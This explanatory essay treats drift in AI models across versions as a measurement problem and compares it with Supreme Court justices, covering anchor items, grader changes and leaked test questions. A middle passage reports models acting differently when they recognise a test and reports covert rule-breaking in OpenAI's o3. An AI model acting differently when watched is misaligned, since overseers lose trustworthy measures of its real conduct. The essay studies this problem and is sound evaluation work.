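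An analyst can test the method for choosing anchors on simulated data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) did this for safety tests in several languages. It simulated sets of prompts in which 10% to 50% had a different difficulty in some languages, and measured how many of those prompts were chosen as anchors. An analyst could do the same for successive versions of an AI system, though the paper did not.

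### A drop in live traffic

Suppose a company promises that its assistant will not take sides on contested political issues. The assistant stays neutral 95% of the time when users ask a direct question, but 60% of the time when they state an opinion and press it to agree.

In January, 80% of these conversations are direct questions, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88%. By June an election campaign is under way and only half are direct questions, so the rate falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%. With 10,000 graded conversations in each month, the standard error of the difference is about half a point, so the 10.5-point fall is too large to be explained by chance. Anyone watching the monthly figure would conclude that the assistant had become more partisan.

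The company also keeps 200 anchor items, consisting of 120 direct questions and 80 prompts that press the assistant to agree. It gives each item to both versions of the assistant 50 times.

| Test | January version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| January's conversations | 88.0% | not run |
| June's conversations | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Anchor items | 81.0% | 81.1% |

On the anchor items, the rate rises by 0.1 points. If the change on individual items has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average is 8 ÷ √200 = 0.57, and the 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to +1.2. This rules out a fall of anywhere near 10 points on questions of these kinds. The company also gave the January version the opening messages of June's conversations, and it too scored 77.5%, so the difference came from a change in the users rather than in the assistant.

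The anchors would still miss a change on any kind of request they do not include. Even if the assistant is steady, it may not be satisfactory, because it still takes sides in 40% of conversations where users press it.

### What is easier than with judges

An analyst can ask an AI system exactly the same question again, which is impossible with the Supreme Court. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models don't get tired or improve with practice during a test, so every model can answer every question and link different sets of questions. The analyst can also collect thousands of answers from each version, far more than the number of votes a justice casts in a term.

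Repeating the same questions also shows how much of the variation is noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this with chatbots over 25 days. For four of the model settings, ratings of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. Most of that difference was already present after one day, and the following 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points. The chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election, so even this small increase may reflect the news.

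The greatest advantage of studying AI systems rather than judges is that old versions can be stored. A company that has kept an old model can run it on today's questions, whereas an analyst cannot ask the Harry Blackmun of 1970 to decide a case from 1994. People outside the company often can't run old models either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3's conversations from February 2026 with the same conversations run on Grok 4.3 in July, and found that the two models differed in which users they gave a position to. Grok 3 was no longer available by July, so the comparison was possible only because someone had saved the February answers, and nobody could ask Grok 3 a follow-up question.

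### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Reusing a question after it becomes public is risky because later models may have been trained on it. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had AI models review research papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In a separate check on papers whose decisions were already public, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the titles. It named a first author for 27 papers and was right every time. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it claimed to recognise, when about five acceptances would have been expected. The sample is small, and such claims are not always true, since the same model also claimed to recognise papers that first appeared months after its release.

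Keeping the anchor questions private reduces the risk that a model learns the answers. If an anchor leaks, the analyst can write a replacement and link it to the old scale by running both questions on an archived model version from before the leak. If a later version improves only on the leaked questions, it has probably learned the answers. This advice is an inference from how testing agencies replace old questions.

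A system may also recognise a question as a test without having seen it before. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that training designed to prevent covert rule-breaking had reduced it in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in their tests. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The two organisations could not rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

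Test awareness distorts a comparison between versions of a system mainly when it differs between them. Suppose a system breaks a rule in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test and in 2% when it does. If the old version recognises 10% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2%. If the new version recognises 60%, its measured rate is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2%. The system seems to have improved by 4 percentage points, although it behaves exactly as before with real users.

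Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice that models can recognise when they are being tested. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested, and he found no less drift on his own most test-like questions than on the others. He also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Kaplan suggests drawing test questions unpredictably from real use. Judges don't present this difficulty, because their votes in real cases are the behaviour researchers want to measure.

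### Changes that come all at once

In the Martin-Quinn model, a justice moves a little every term, but an AI system may stay exactly the same for months and then change overnight. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how evenly models treat requests from opposite political sides. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. The Martin-Quinn model's smoothing would blur these jumps between versions, as it blurs a sudden change in a justice's position.

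A better choice is to estimate each version separately. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the Gaussian process prior for justices, mention that some earlier work on Congress estimated members' positions separately in each period. This suits AI systems because the analyst can collect enough answers to do without smoothing. If the provider doesn't announce updates, running the anchors weekly would show roughly when a change happened. Both suggestions are inferences, since the AI studies described here mostly compare a few versions or dates.

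### When the grader changes too

Few companies can afford to have people read thousands of answers, so they often use another AI model as a grader. Kaplan argues that the grader need not be perfect. If it makes the same mistakes when grading the old and new versions of a model, the mistakes mostly cancel when the analyst subtracts one score from the other. They don't cancel if the grader has changed between the two tests.

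If the assistant's true rate of neutral answers falls from 81% to 71%, but an updated grader is more lenient and adds 10 points, the reported rate stays at 81%, just as it would if neither the assistant nor the grader had changed. This is the shared-shift problem again, with the assistant in place of the justices and the grader in place of the cut points.

Guo's main study shows how much a grader can change between versions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 82% of a sample of papers on the accept side. The next three versions put 46%, 54% and 17% there, and Opus 5.5, released in September, put only 12%. Of the human reviews of the same papers, 31% were on the accept side. A gap remained between the first and last versions even when the models were told that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions. The models were judging research, not morals, but a company that used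 successive versions to grade an assistant could face the same problem.

The ranking of the papers was more stable than the acceptance rate. On another 57 papers, the rankings from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.73, although the two models' acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Similarly, ranking justices within a term is more reliable than comparing their scores across decades.

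*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a second kind of anchor, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, to tell whether the grader or the system has changed. The current grader rescores these answers at regular intervals. Since the answers and the human grades stay the same, any shift in the scores must come from the grader. When Li secretly replaced one version of the grader with another, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, it did so in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, which tests for a change every time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

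Li's method attributes the change to the grader whenever both sets of scores shift at about the same time, so it can miss a change in the system that coincides with one in the grader. An analyst who kept the old answers can rescore them with the new grader. In the example above, the new grader would give the old answers 91% and the new ones 81% (71% + 10 points), revealing the 10-point fall.

It also helps to choose a grader from a different company. Two models with the same training data and methods may change together, much as a crime wave could move nine justices at once. (This is an inference from the Court, and a different company's grader can still change.)

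### Are the two cases too different to compare?

A critic could object that a justice is one person who reads briefs, hears argument and answers publicly for a vote, whereas a language model's output depends heavily on how a request is worded. Aldahoul and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that people feel pressure to reconcile conflicting views and protect their reputations, and that language models do not. In their view, a model has different patterns of answers for different roles and instructions, rather than a single hidden ideology.

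Their data suggest that these patterns are nonetheless fairly stable. When they reworded a survey question or dropped the instruction to pretend to be a voter, agreement with the original answers was about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' answers were also about as consistently liberal or conservative as those of strongly partisan voters. A position on a left-right line can therefore summarise a model's answers in a given role, but that position depends on the role. The models looked moderate beside the justices and strikingly liberal beside ordinary voters, so an analyst comparing versions must keep the role and instructions the same.

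A harder objection is that a new version may not be the same system. When a company trains a new model and gives it the old name, the change may be more like a president filling a vacant seat than a justice changing her mind, so not every difference between versions should be called drift. Further training of an existing model is closer to a change in one judge. This distinction matters little, however, to a user who relies on a promise about the assistant's behaviour, and the anchor items measure the difference between versions in both cases.

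The comparison between judges and AI systems holds best for the logic of measurement. In both cases, a change in the rate of a given answer can come from the respondent, the questions or the scoring, and the analyst needs something fixed to tell them apart. Findings about why justices drift, how fast and in which direction do not carry over to AI systems, so Blackmun's move to the left is no reason to expect a chatbot to move left.
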